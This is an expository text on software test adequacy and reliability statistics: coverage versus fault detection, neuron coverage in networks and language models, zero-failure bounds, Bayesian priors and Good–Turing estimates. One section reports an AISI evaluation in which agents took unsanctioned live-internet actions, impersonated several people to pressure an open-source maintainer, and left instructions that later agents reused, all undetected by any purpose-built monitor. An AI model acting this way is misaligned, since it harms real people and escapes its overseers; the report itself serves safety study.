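Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs with between 80,000 and 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random suites from tests written by the programs' developers, in batches of 1,000 suites of the same size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on). As faults they used *mutants*, copies of a program with one small planted change, such as a negated condition. They measured a suite's effectiveness as the share of mutants it detected.

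To compare coverage with effectiveness they used *Kendall's τ*. It considers every pair of suites and asks whether the one with higher coverage also detects more mutants:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs.

τ is 1 if higher coverage always went with more detected mutants, and 0 if it went with more as often as with fewer. Across the five programs, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95, which looks like strong support for coverage.

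However, these comparisons mixed suites of 3 tests with suites of 1,000. A made-up example shows how misleading that can be:

| Suite | Tests | Coverage | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30% | 5 |
| B | 10 | 32% | 7 |
| C | 10 | 34% | 4 |
| D | 10 | 36% | 6 |
| E | 100 | 70% | 15 |
| F | 100 | 72% | 17 |
| G | 100 | 74% | 14 |
| H | 100 | 76% | 16 |

The eight suites make 28 pairs. The suite with higher coverage finds more faults in 22 of them and fewer in 6, so τ is (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57. But among the four small suites, it finds more in three pairs and fewer in three, so τ is zero, and the same is true of the four large ones. The whole correlation comes from comparing small suites with large ones. A hundred tests reach more code than ten, but they also try more values in the code that ten tests already reach, which can expose a fault such as the overflow in the binary search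 without adding coverage.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell, though by very different amounts. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and the kind of coverage. Coverage was therefore still informative for some programs, but a tester could not have known in advance which ones.

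They also calculated a second score, which counts only the mutants in code that the suite runs and so measures how thoroughly the suite tests the code it reaches. For the database program HSQLDB, τ between coverage and this score was −0.35 even when suites of all sizes were pooled. Suites with more coverage tended to detect a smaller share of the mutants in the code they ran.

Stricter criteria did no better. Statement coverage, branch coverage and a more demanding criterion related to MC/DC ranked the suites in almost the same order, with a τ of about 0.9 between any two. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that the aviation industry's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their evidence for this is weak, because nobody had written these tests to satisfy such a criterion, and the random suites rarely reached very high coverage. Some earlier studies had found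 that coverage began to matter only at those levels.

### The case against holding size fixed

At the same conference in 2014, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite result. They compared 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants detected, and that adding suite size did not improve their predictions. In 2020, Gopinath and Holmes joined Chen and others in trying to settle the matter. Their paper, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, argues that suite size is not a confounding variable and that researchers should not hold it fixed.

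The size of a test suite may affect fault finding partly through coverage. If a new test finds a fault in a branch that no earlier test had run, it does so because it runs that branch. To that extent, size is not a confounding variable, which would affect coverage and fault finding separately and make them correlate even if neither influenced the other. Correlations alone cannot show how much of the effect of size comes through coverage.

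Holding size fixed also removes most of the variation in coverage. In the table above, coverage ranges from 30% to 76%, but it varies by only 6 points within each size. If size completely determined coverage, suites of equal size would all have equal coverage, and the correlation between coverage and fault detection at a fixed size would be undefined. Chen and colleagues therefore regard the question of whether size or coverage "explains" fault detection as badly posed.

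They add that random suites of a fixed size are unlike the ones developers write, because developers don't aim for an exact number of tests. Tests also vary in size, since one may check a single value and another a whole program. They cite a finding that developers who wanted to expose a known defect were as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one.

Their most technical objection concerns studies that ask whether each suite detects one particular fault. The answer is yes or no, and a yes-or-no variable cannot correlate perfectly with a continuous one such as coverage. If a share p of the suites detect the fault, and coverage follows a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is

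r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the point on the standard bell curve that a share p of values exceed. (This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, not Kendall's τ.) If half the suites detect the fault, z is 0 and the maximum is 0.80. If 10% or 90% detect it, the maximum is 0.58, and at 1% or 99% it is 0.27.

This happens with real faults. For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests detect one fault in the Closure compiler. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests has about a 0.9²³, or 0.09, probability of missing all 23. So 91% of such suites detect the fault, and the maximum correlation between coverage and detection is 0.56. Under the standard labels, even this maximum counts as only moderate.

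The ceiling does not explain the results for Joda Time, since Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of thousands of mutants that each suite detected and compared ranks. Suites of equal size varied little in coverage, which may explain part of the drop, but their basic observation still holds. If we know only that one suite covers 75% of a program and another covers 33%, we can reasonably expect the first to find more failures, but we may learn little more from the coverage figures once we also know how many tests each suite contains.

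For a developer deciding which tests to write, a direct comparison is more useful than a correlation. Chen and colleagues ask whether tests chosen to meet a criterion detect more faults than the same number chosen at random. For 231 real faults, suites chosen to detect every mutant were more likely to find the fault than suites chosen for full code coverage. They were also much larger, so these results alone cannot show whether they did better because mutants are better goals or because they contained more tests.

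### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Researchers questioned coverage in neural networks within two years of the first criterion. In 2019, Li and colleagues warned that structural coverage could be misleading, and Dong and colleagues reported only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, a network's resistance to small changes in its inputs.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised coverage to see how this affected the tests. Their eight networks were all small or old by today's standards: four digit classifiers with between 478 and about 35,000 neurons, two classifiers of small colour images with more than half a million neurons each, and two networks that steer a car.

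They began with two standard programs that search for adversarial examples, and added a term to the search objective that penalises uneven activation within a layer. The search therefore also favoured pictures that activate neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. By varying the term's weight, the layers it applied to and the attack settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 pictures in total.

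They counted a defect whenever an attack succeeded. They also scored how natural the pictures looked, using automatic measures of realism, and how evenly the network's answers were spread. A suite in which the network reads almost every picture as an 8 scores low on evenness. For each property they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage:

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
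|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking pictures | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenly spread answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The remaining 29 correlations between neuron coverage and successful attacks were weakly positive or absent. Higher coverage was therefore associated with fewer successful attacks about half the time, and almost never with many more successful attacks.

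The design of the experiment may have contributed to this result. The search could change each picture only slightly, so it had to divide those changes between two goals, and changes that activate more neurons may not be the ones that alter the model's answer. The study is therefore good evidence against telling a test generator to maximise neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about test suites collected in another way and measured for coverage afterwards. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn mainly against making neuron coverage the objective, and they do not call it useless.

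Kim and colleagues cite two studies of coverage and network quality, by Yan and colleagues (2020) and Yang and colleagues (2022), as evidence that higher coverage does not always go with a better model. Model quality is a harder test for coverage than finding failures, since a suite may reveal many failures that developers cannot repair.

### Ranking suites in advance

Yuan and colleagues obtained more favourable results for NLC, their measure of how widely a network's activations spread. They pointed out that scores on different criteria cannot be compared directly because the scales differ. So they ranked several test suites by quality in advance and checked which criteria reproduced the ranking.

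One ranking compared three test sets by diversity. An ordinary set of 10,000 pictures ranked as the most diverse, followed by 100,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures, and then 10,000 noisy copies of 100 pictures.

Yuan and colleagues also expected a suite of successful adversarial examples to have more coverage than the ordinary test set, and many existing criteria ranked it higher. They then added a control suite of 1,000 pictures with the same kind of adversarial changes, but chosen so that the network's predictions stayed the same. They expected this suite to have less coverage than the 10,000 ordinary pictures, because it was ten times smaller and caused no new failures, but only NLC ranked it lower.

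Yuan and colleagues concluded that the other criteria had been responding to the unusual look of altered pictures rather than to the failures. This result matters even to someone who rejects NLC, because many earlier studies had supported a criterion by showing that it rises when adversarial examples are added to a suite. If it rises just as much for altered pictures that the network still classifies correctly, the increase is not evidence that the suite finds more failures.

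Kim and colleagues object to the rankings themselves. Coverage measures how much of a system the tests have exercised, and a suite can find a fault while exercising very little. In the binary search, for example, the search that overflows takes only two of the program's six branches, while the two short searches that take all six don't expose the fault. Branch coverage ranks these suites correctly by how much code they run, but in the wrong order for finding the fault. Similarly, a criterion is not necessarily wrong if it gives a suite of adversarial examples less coverage than a broad set of ordinary pictures.

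Diversity has a similar problem, because people can measure it in several ways. Two images may have similar pixels but produce very different activations, as an adversarial example and its original often do. A diverse test suite may also consist mostly of odd cases and leave the ordinary ones untested.

To show that the assumed ranking can fail, Kim and colleagues compared the distribution of activations in a full set of test pictures with the distribution in smaller or noisier sets. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical:

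| Set of pictures compared with the full test set | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 100 pictures, one from each of 100 clusters | 0.0000218 |
| Noisy copies of those 100 pictures | 0.0000795 |
| Noisy copies of 100 pictures from a single cluster | 0.0114 |

Choosing the 100 pictures at random gave an average of 0.0000587. By this measure, noisy copies of 100 well-chosen or even random pictures are almost as diverse as the whole test set, so a criterion that gives both similar coverage could be right.

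The warning is fair, but the measure is lenient. It compares average activation histograms, and two suites can use each neuron about equally often while containing different kinds of picture. If none of the 100 originals is a 4 with a closed top, adding noise will not produce one. In the ordinary sense, 10,000 real pictures are surely more varied than 10,000 noisy copies of 100. But a criterion may reproduce this ranking perfectly and still not help predict failures.

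Kim and colleagues suggest building a series of test suites, each containing all the tests of the one before, and measuring how strongly a criterion responds as the suite improves. They also recommend judging criteria by real or planted faults, but note that no comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues used NLC to guide the creation of new tests, and Kim and colleagues call that design sound.

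### The definition of failure changes the verdict

Suppose one test suite for the digit classifier contains 1,000 varied real digits. The classifier misreads 20 of them, which fall into five groups of similar pictures. Another suite contains 1,000 altered copies of a single 4, and the classifier misreads 900 of them, all in much the same way. A coverage criterion scores the varied suite higher.

The suite that the criterion picked is worse by number of failures found, 20 to 900, but better if each group of similar failures counts as one fault, five to one. Only the varied suite helps estimate the failure rate in use, and its estimate is 0.02 regardless of its coverage.

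Published studies also differ in what they count as a fault. Most work on coverage in neural networks has counted adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues complain that researchers have paid little attention to ordinary inputs that a network gets wrong. They add that developers also think of faults as mistakes in the training code or badly chosen settings.

They tried this broader definition on 101 faulty versions of a picture classifier, produced by a tool that plants typical developer mistakes. The ordinary test set detected 44 of them. A version of the test set with adversarial changes that left the original network's answers the same detected 46. Under the definition that Yuan and colleagues used, the altered pictures reveal no faults, because the original network's answers do not change. Kim and colleagues explain that the changes push pictures close to the boundary between two answers,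 where a slightly different network is more likely to give a different answer.

A difference of two detections out of 101 doesn't show that the altered pictures are better. This comparison also gave the altered pictures a better chance than the original one did, because Kim and colleagues apparently altered the whole test set, while Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 pictures. Still, the result shows that a suite that looks useless under one definition of failure can be useful under another.

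### Harmless changes and errors in transformers

Ren and colleagues applied a control like that of Yuan and colleagues to language models. Their main results come from Google's BERT (2018) and T5 (2019) and a Llama model by Meta (2023), which have 110 million, 220 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All three are small or old by the standards of 2026. The results were similar across these sizes, but they may not hold for models that are far larger or that work as agents.

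For each classification task, they started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They then made two altered copies of each text, both new to the model, one that it still classified correctly and one that it got wrong. In a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer.

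Adding the failures to the original texts often raised coverage considerably. On Llama, neuron boundary coverage, which counts activations outside the range seen in training, went from 45.0% to as much as 67.5%. On its own this looks like a criterion that detects failures. But the harmless copies raised it almost as much, as the average increases in percentage points show:

| Criterion | Llama type: harmless / failing | BERT type: harmless / failing | T5 type: harmless / failing |
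|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 / 4.1 | 2.4 / 2.6 | 2.8 / 3.0 |
| 100-multisection coverage | 3.8 / 4.2 | 2.8 / 2.9 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 / 22.1 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 20.8 / 19.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 / 0.6 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |

Ren and colleagues report that, across all criteria and models, failing copies added only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than harmless ones. They also give a figure of 0.28, and the averages in their table come to about 0.23, but the difference is small in all three cases.

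Failing copies added more coverage, by a statistically significant margin, in 16 of the 33 combinations of criterion and model type. For models of the Llama type, they added about twice as much neuron coverage at the high threshold and several times as much causal coverage, though from a very low base. Coverage therefore carries some information about failures, but too little for a tester to use. On the Llama type, 5,000 failures raised 100-multisection coverage by 4.2 points and 5,000 correct answers raised it by 3.8, so a tester who saw a rise of about 4 points could not tell which kind of text had caused it.

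### Diversity and class balance

The same criteria were much better indicators of how varied a suite is. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two suites of slightly altered copies of a few of them, one larger and one smaller. They expected the originals to have the most coverage and the smaller suite of copies the least. Of 33 combinations of criterion, setting and model, 26 gave this order. Three suites can be ranked in six ways, so chance alone would produce this order about five or six times. The 33 combinations are not independent, because several apply different thresholds to the same activations, but the result is still far better than chance. With translation and summarisation tasks included, 44 of 55 rankings matched the expected order.

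Boundary coverage ranked the suites correctly every time. On Llama, coverage was 45.0% for the original texts, 36.2% for the larger suite of copies and 26.3% for the smaller one. NLC and its order-dependent variant ranked the suites correctly in only three of six cases on the classification tasks, probably because many similar texts can lower the spread of activations.

Another experiment compared suites with texts from one class or two, such as only positive reviews or both positive and negative ones. Here 30 of 33 combinations gave the expected order. Boundary coverage on Llama again shows the effect clearly:

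| Suite | Boundary coverage |
|---|---|
| 2,500 texts from one class | 31.3% |
| 5,000 texts from one class | 32.7% |
| 2,500 texts from each of two classes | 45.0% |

Doubling the number of texts raised coverage by 1.4 points when the added texts came from the same class, and by 13.7 points when they came from another class. In this case coverage depended much more on the variety of the texts than on their number, so it measured more than how many tests were run.

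Kim and colleagues' objection also applies to these experiments, because Ren and colleagues decided in advance how coverage should rank the suites. The design is still a reasonable way to check whether coverage can detect missing kinds of text. However, anyone with labelled texts can count the classes directly, which takes far less work than recording millions of activations. Coverage would be more useful if it also revealed missing varieties that nobody had labelled, such as sarcastic reviews, but these experiments did not test for that.

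### Small gains from guidance

If coverage barely distinguishes failures from harmless changes, it probably doesn't help much in finding failures. Ren and colleagues tested this by altering texts at random, such as by replacing words with synonyms or changing the tense, until they had 10,000 new ones. In the versions of the test guided by coverage, the program kept any altered text that increased coverage and altered it again.

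| Method | Texts that caused an error, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The combined method raised the share of errors from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points, so the same number of texts produced 29% more errors. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35 points, but its results support the higher figure.) Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more errors than random changes did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

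The gain from the combined method is too large to dismiss as chance, and it fits with the other results. The program keeps unusual texts and makes them more unusual, and language models may well make more mistakes on such texts. But repeated changes also make the oracle less reliable. After several synonyms and a change of tense, a text's meaning may have changed enough to make its original label wrong. Some of the additional errors could then be correct answers for the changed text.

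### Novelty is not the same as failure

The experiments with harmless controls suggest that most neural coverage criteria respond to new kinds of input, whether or not the system handles them correctly. This would explain why early studies saw coverage rise with adversarial examples, why Yuan and colleagues saw it rise with altered pictures that caused no errors, and why the criteria Ren and colleagues studied could detect a second class of texts but could hardly detect errors. The same is true to a lesser degree of ordinary code, where a test can run a new branch without revealing a fault.

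Favoring new inputs helps find more failures when unfamiliar inputs fail more often than familiar ones. Suppose the digit classifier misreads 2% of familiar digits and 10% of unfamiliar ones. Testing a thousand familiar digits would then reveal about 20 failures, and testing a thousand unfamiliar ones about 100. If both rates were 2%, seeking out unfamiliar digits would raise coverage but find no more failures. Coverage would be the same whether the classifier misread 2% or 10% of unfamiliar digits, because it does not depend on how often the answers are wrong.

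Some failures may add very little coverage. When a digit classifier misclassifies a 4 with a closed top as a 9, it probably does so because the image produces much the same activations as a real 9. If the test suite already contains plenty of 9s, adding this 4 would hardly change the coverage, although it reveals a fault that the other tests missed.

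## How many passing tests rule out a given failure rate

Random tests drawn from the operational distribution can be used to estimate the failure rate θ, and they put an upper limit on it even when they all pass. Coverage cannot be used this way, even when it is full, because it does not depend on how often the system's answers are wrong.

### The zero-failure bound

If a system has failure rate θ, it passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as θ grows, so a long run of passes is hard to explain if failures are common. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of being misled by a lucky run solves

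(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a system passes all n independent tests, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate θ is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because a system with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n is in the hundreds.

The 95% describes how often the method would give a bound above the true θ if the testing were repeated many times. It is not the probability that this system's θ is below the bound, which also depends on how likely each value of θ was before the tests.

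| θ to rule out | Passing tests needed, 95% | Passing tests needed, 99% | Time for 95%, one test per second | Failures per day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes | 1,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 35 days | 1,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 95 years | 1 |

The last column shows why a very low failure rate may still be too high. Three million passing tests are more than most developers will ever run, but a service used a billion times a day with a θ of 10⁻⁶ still fails about 1,000 times daily.

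These numbers hold only if no test fails. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a failure rate of 10⁻³ takes about 4,700 tests instead of 2,995.

The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, because the oracle reduces each test to a pass or a failure, whether the input is a picture of 784 pixels or a prompt of 100,000 tokens. The chance of n passes depends only on θ and n. However, the bound applies only to the average failure rate over the distribution, so even a very low bound does not rule out adversarial examples.

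### What can invalidate the bound

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the right distribution, that the oracle is reliable, and that the system doesn't change. Each assumption can fail without any sign in the test results.

Suppose the digit classifier passes 3,000 tests, which puts θ below 0.1%. If the tests were 30 noisy copies each of 100 pictures, and the copies of a picture always pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests count as only 100, and the bound is 3%. Running a language model 30 times on each of 100 prompts has a similar effect, to the extent that failures depend on the prompt and not on random token sampling.

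Now suppose the 3,000 pictures are independent, and the classifier reads adults' digits perfectly but misreads 2% of children's. If children write 1% of the digits, θ is 0.02%, and all 3,000 tests pass with a probability of 55%. The tester correctly concludes that θ is below 0.1%. Then schools start using the system, and children write half the digits. θ is now 1%, ten times the bound. In general, if no kind of input becomes more than r times as common, θ can grow at most r-fold. Here r is 50, so the bound on θ rises to 5%. If a kind of input never occurred before, r is infinite and the tests give no bound.

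The bound on θ is inversely proportional to the fraction of failures the oracle detects. If it detects only half, 3,000 apparent passes limit θ to 0.2%, and if it detects a tenth, to 1%. More tests cannot remove doubt about whether the oracle works at all. If there is a 1% chance that it accepts everything, and that chance does not depend on how good the system is, then even after a billion passes there is at least a 1% chance that the tests gave no information about θ.

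The bound also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the program. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure. A developer who retrains a model every week would therefore have to restart the count of passing tests every week.

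### An evaluation with 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, has published a case in which all four assumptions are doubtful. In July 2026 it carried out 122 runs with seven models on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks on which an agent must solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst run, an agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source project and posed as several people to press the maintainer into accepting it.

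If we count each such run as a failure and treat the runs as independent, the figures give these limits:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Observed rate | Upper limit on θ, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 13% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |

The other five models had no failures, but their combined record is still compatible with a failure in one run out of 15. They had about nine runs each on average, and nine clean runs of a single model rule out only failure rates above 28%. Even if all 122 runs had been clean, they would have ruled out only rates above 2.4%.

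But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The runs therefore differed in task as well as model, so a single θ for all of them would mean little.

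The evaluation had no monitor designed to detect such behaviour. AISI reviewed all 122 runs only after general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. It is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. One run is enough to show that these agents can act this way, but the evaluation gives no usable failure rate for the public versions of the models.

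### Testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced the same arithmetic long before they used learned systems. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this figure is reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

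Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for such rates. Their example is a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one. The zero-failure bound requires about three times as much testing.

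One possible shortcut is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose failure probability per input dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, 23 faults would have to be repaired before the program met the requirement, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns in a military control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, so the ones that remain are rare. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

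Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10¹². Butler and Finelli object that confirming independence at such low rates would take the same impossible amount of testing. When Knight and Leveson tested independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than it predicts. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Networks trained on the same pictures should be at least as likely to share failures.

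Driving is a more familiar case. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With a mile as the unit of testing, the zero-failure bound gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If people do die, the distances are much greater:

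| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers (no failures in the test) | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| The rate is 20% better than that of human drivers (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

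Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. Even with no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Waymo has more than enough miles to compare crash rates, but the comparison assumes similar roads, and the cars' software has presumably changed many times over those miles.

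These calculations give different limits for different systems. Butler and Finelli found that testing could be feasible for a slow system. If a program makes one decision a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring the reliability of critical software is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Guidance for the UK nuclear industry in the early 1990s did not let engineers assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ each time a safety system has to act, and 30,000 passing tests can support a claim of 10⁻⁴.

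Many learned systems are easier to run in bulk than an aircraft, because a developer can classify millions of pictures in parallel. The bottleneck is then the oracle, the means of deciding whether each answer is correct. At five seconds a picture, checking three million answers by hand takes about two working years, and checking three billion takes two thousand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the same point about ordinary software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after twenty years. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the oracle and the test equipment had become more important than the number of tests. Failure rates still too low to verify this way require other methods, such as sampling failures more often than they occur in use and correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

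### When prior evidence can replace tests

One reply is that testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how the developers built it, how similar systems have performed, or what someone has proved about its design. Bayesian statistics expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution over failure rates, the *prior*, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini describe the prior by two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

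((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

With a = 1 and b = 0, their version of complete ignorance, the probability of surviving another t₀ hours after t₀ hours without a failure is one half. A tester who wants an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours must therefore first observe 10⁹ failure-free hours. With a = 1 and a positive b, the median time to failure is b hours before the test and b + t₀ hours after it. To reach a median of a million hours with 1,000 hours of testing, the tester must already believe before the test that the median is 999,000 hours. The prior works like a record of earlier tests, and in this example it supplies 99.9% of the evidence.

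Another kind of prior saves more tests. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini put more emphasis on the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults at all. Suppose a tester gives this a probability of 90% and thinks that otherwise θ is 10⁻⁶. After n passing tests, the probability that the program is faulty is

0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ).

If the tester assumes that a faulty program would have a failure rate θ of 10⁻⁶, the probability that the program is faulty falls to 5% after about 750,000 passing tests, a quarter of the three million needed without a prior. If the tester assumes a θ of 10⁻³, 750 tests are enough. But those tests would hardly ever expose a fault with a θ of 10⁻⁶, so the reduction depends on the tester being right about how often a faulty program would fail.

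The 90% also needs support. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But someone would have to know that all eight programs were free of faults and that the new project is similar to them, and there is no accepted measure of that similarity. In 2011 they complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

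A digit classifier that misreads 2% of its test pictures cannot have a failure rate of zero. The case for a zero failure rate is stronger for narrow failures that ordinary code can prevent. If the harness gives an agent no payment tool and no other way to send money, checking the harness code gives strong evidence that the agent cannot pay a fraudulent invoice, however it responds to the prompt.

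### Kinds of behaviour not yet seen

Testers can also use passing tests to estimate how much unfamiliar behaviour remains. *Fuzzing* is automated testing in which a program creates many mutated inputs, runs them and watches for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist catching animals and recording their species. In fuzzing, a species might be a path through the code or a type of crash. The ecologist can estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet caught, but cannot count those species.

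The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If f₁ kinds have occurred exactly once in n inputs, the *Good–Turing estimate* is

probability that the next input shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

To see why, take one of the n inputs out and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would, precisely if its kind occurred once. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so f₁/n measures how often an input is new. Suppose 10,000 mutated inputs give these counts:

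| Times a kind occurred | Number of kinds | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 30 | 30 |
| Twice | 15 | 30 |
| More often | 55 | 9,940 |
| Total | 100 | 10,000 |

The estimate is 30/10,000, or 0.3%, so about three of the next thousand inputs should show something new. In the earlier example, an agent's 100 runs followed 12 paths, six of which occurred only once, so the chance of a new path on the next run is about 6%.

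Böhme cites a proof that the method's mean squared error is below 1/n for n inputs from any distribution. With 10,000 inputs, the typical error could be as large as one percentage point, more than three times the estimate. He adds, however, that the method seems to be close to the best possible in practice.

If no input has crashed the program so far, a crash would be a new kind of behaviour. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) therefore treats the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error. In the example, this bound is 0.3%, while the zero-failure bound for the same 10,000 passes is 0.03%. The Good–Turing bound is weaker than the zero-failure bound whenever more than about three kinds of behaviour have occurred exactly once. If no kind has occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic because 10,000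 passes cannot exclude a failure rate of 0.01%. The estimate is more useful for predicting how often new behaviour of any sort will appear, including behaviour that no oracle yet classifies as right or wrong.

The result applies to inputs from the fuzzer, which may be very different from those of users. It also depends on the fuzzer drawing inputs from the same distribution throughout. A fuzzer that saves unusual inputs and mutates them changes its distribution as it runs, so kinds of input that had appeared only once may later become common.

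The estimate also depends on how finely the tester distinguishes kinds. If an input can belong to several kinds at once, as when it takes several branches, f₁/n estimates the average number of new kinds per input and may overstate the chance of seeing at least one. Very fine distinctions make the method useless. The 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different patterns of top neurons in VGG-19, and 4,998 of those patterns occurred only once, so the estimated chance of a new pattern was 99.96%, regardless of how well the network classified the photographs.

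## Estimating failures too rare to sample

If a tester runs n independent tests on a system with failure rate θ, the relative error of the estimate (its typical error as a share of θ) is about 1/√(nθ). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 10⁸ tests when θ is 10⁻⁶. The zero-failure bound takes only three million tests, but it gives only an upper limit on θ. Rare-event methods make failures more frequent in testing than in use, then correct the estimate for the difference.

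### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs from a *proposal distribution* q instead of the operational distribution p, and gives each input the weight p(x)/q(x). With fail(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

estimate of θ = (1/n) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × fail(xᵢ).

Importance sampling estimates θ, the probability of failure under the real input distribution p, by drawing inputs from a different distribution q that produces failures more often. It weights each failure by p(x)/q(x), so a failing input that q produces a thousand times as often as p does counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average over all samples approaches θ as their number grows, because q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x). This works only if q can produce every failing input that p can.

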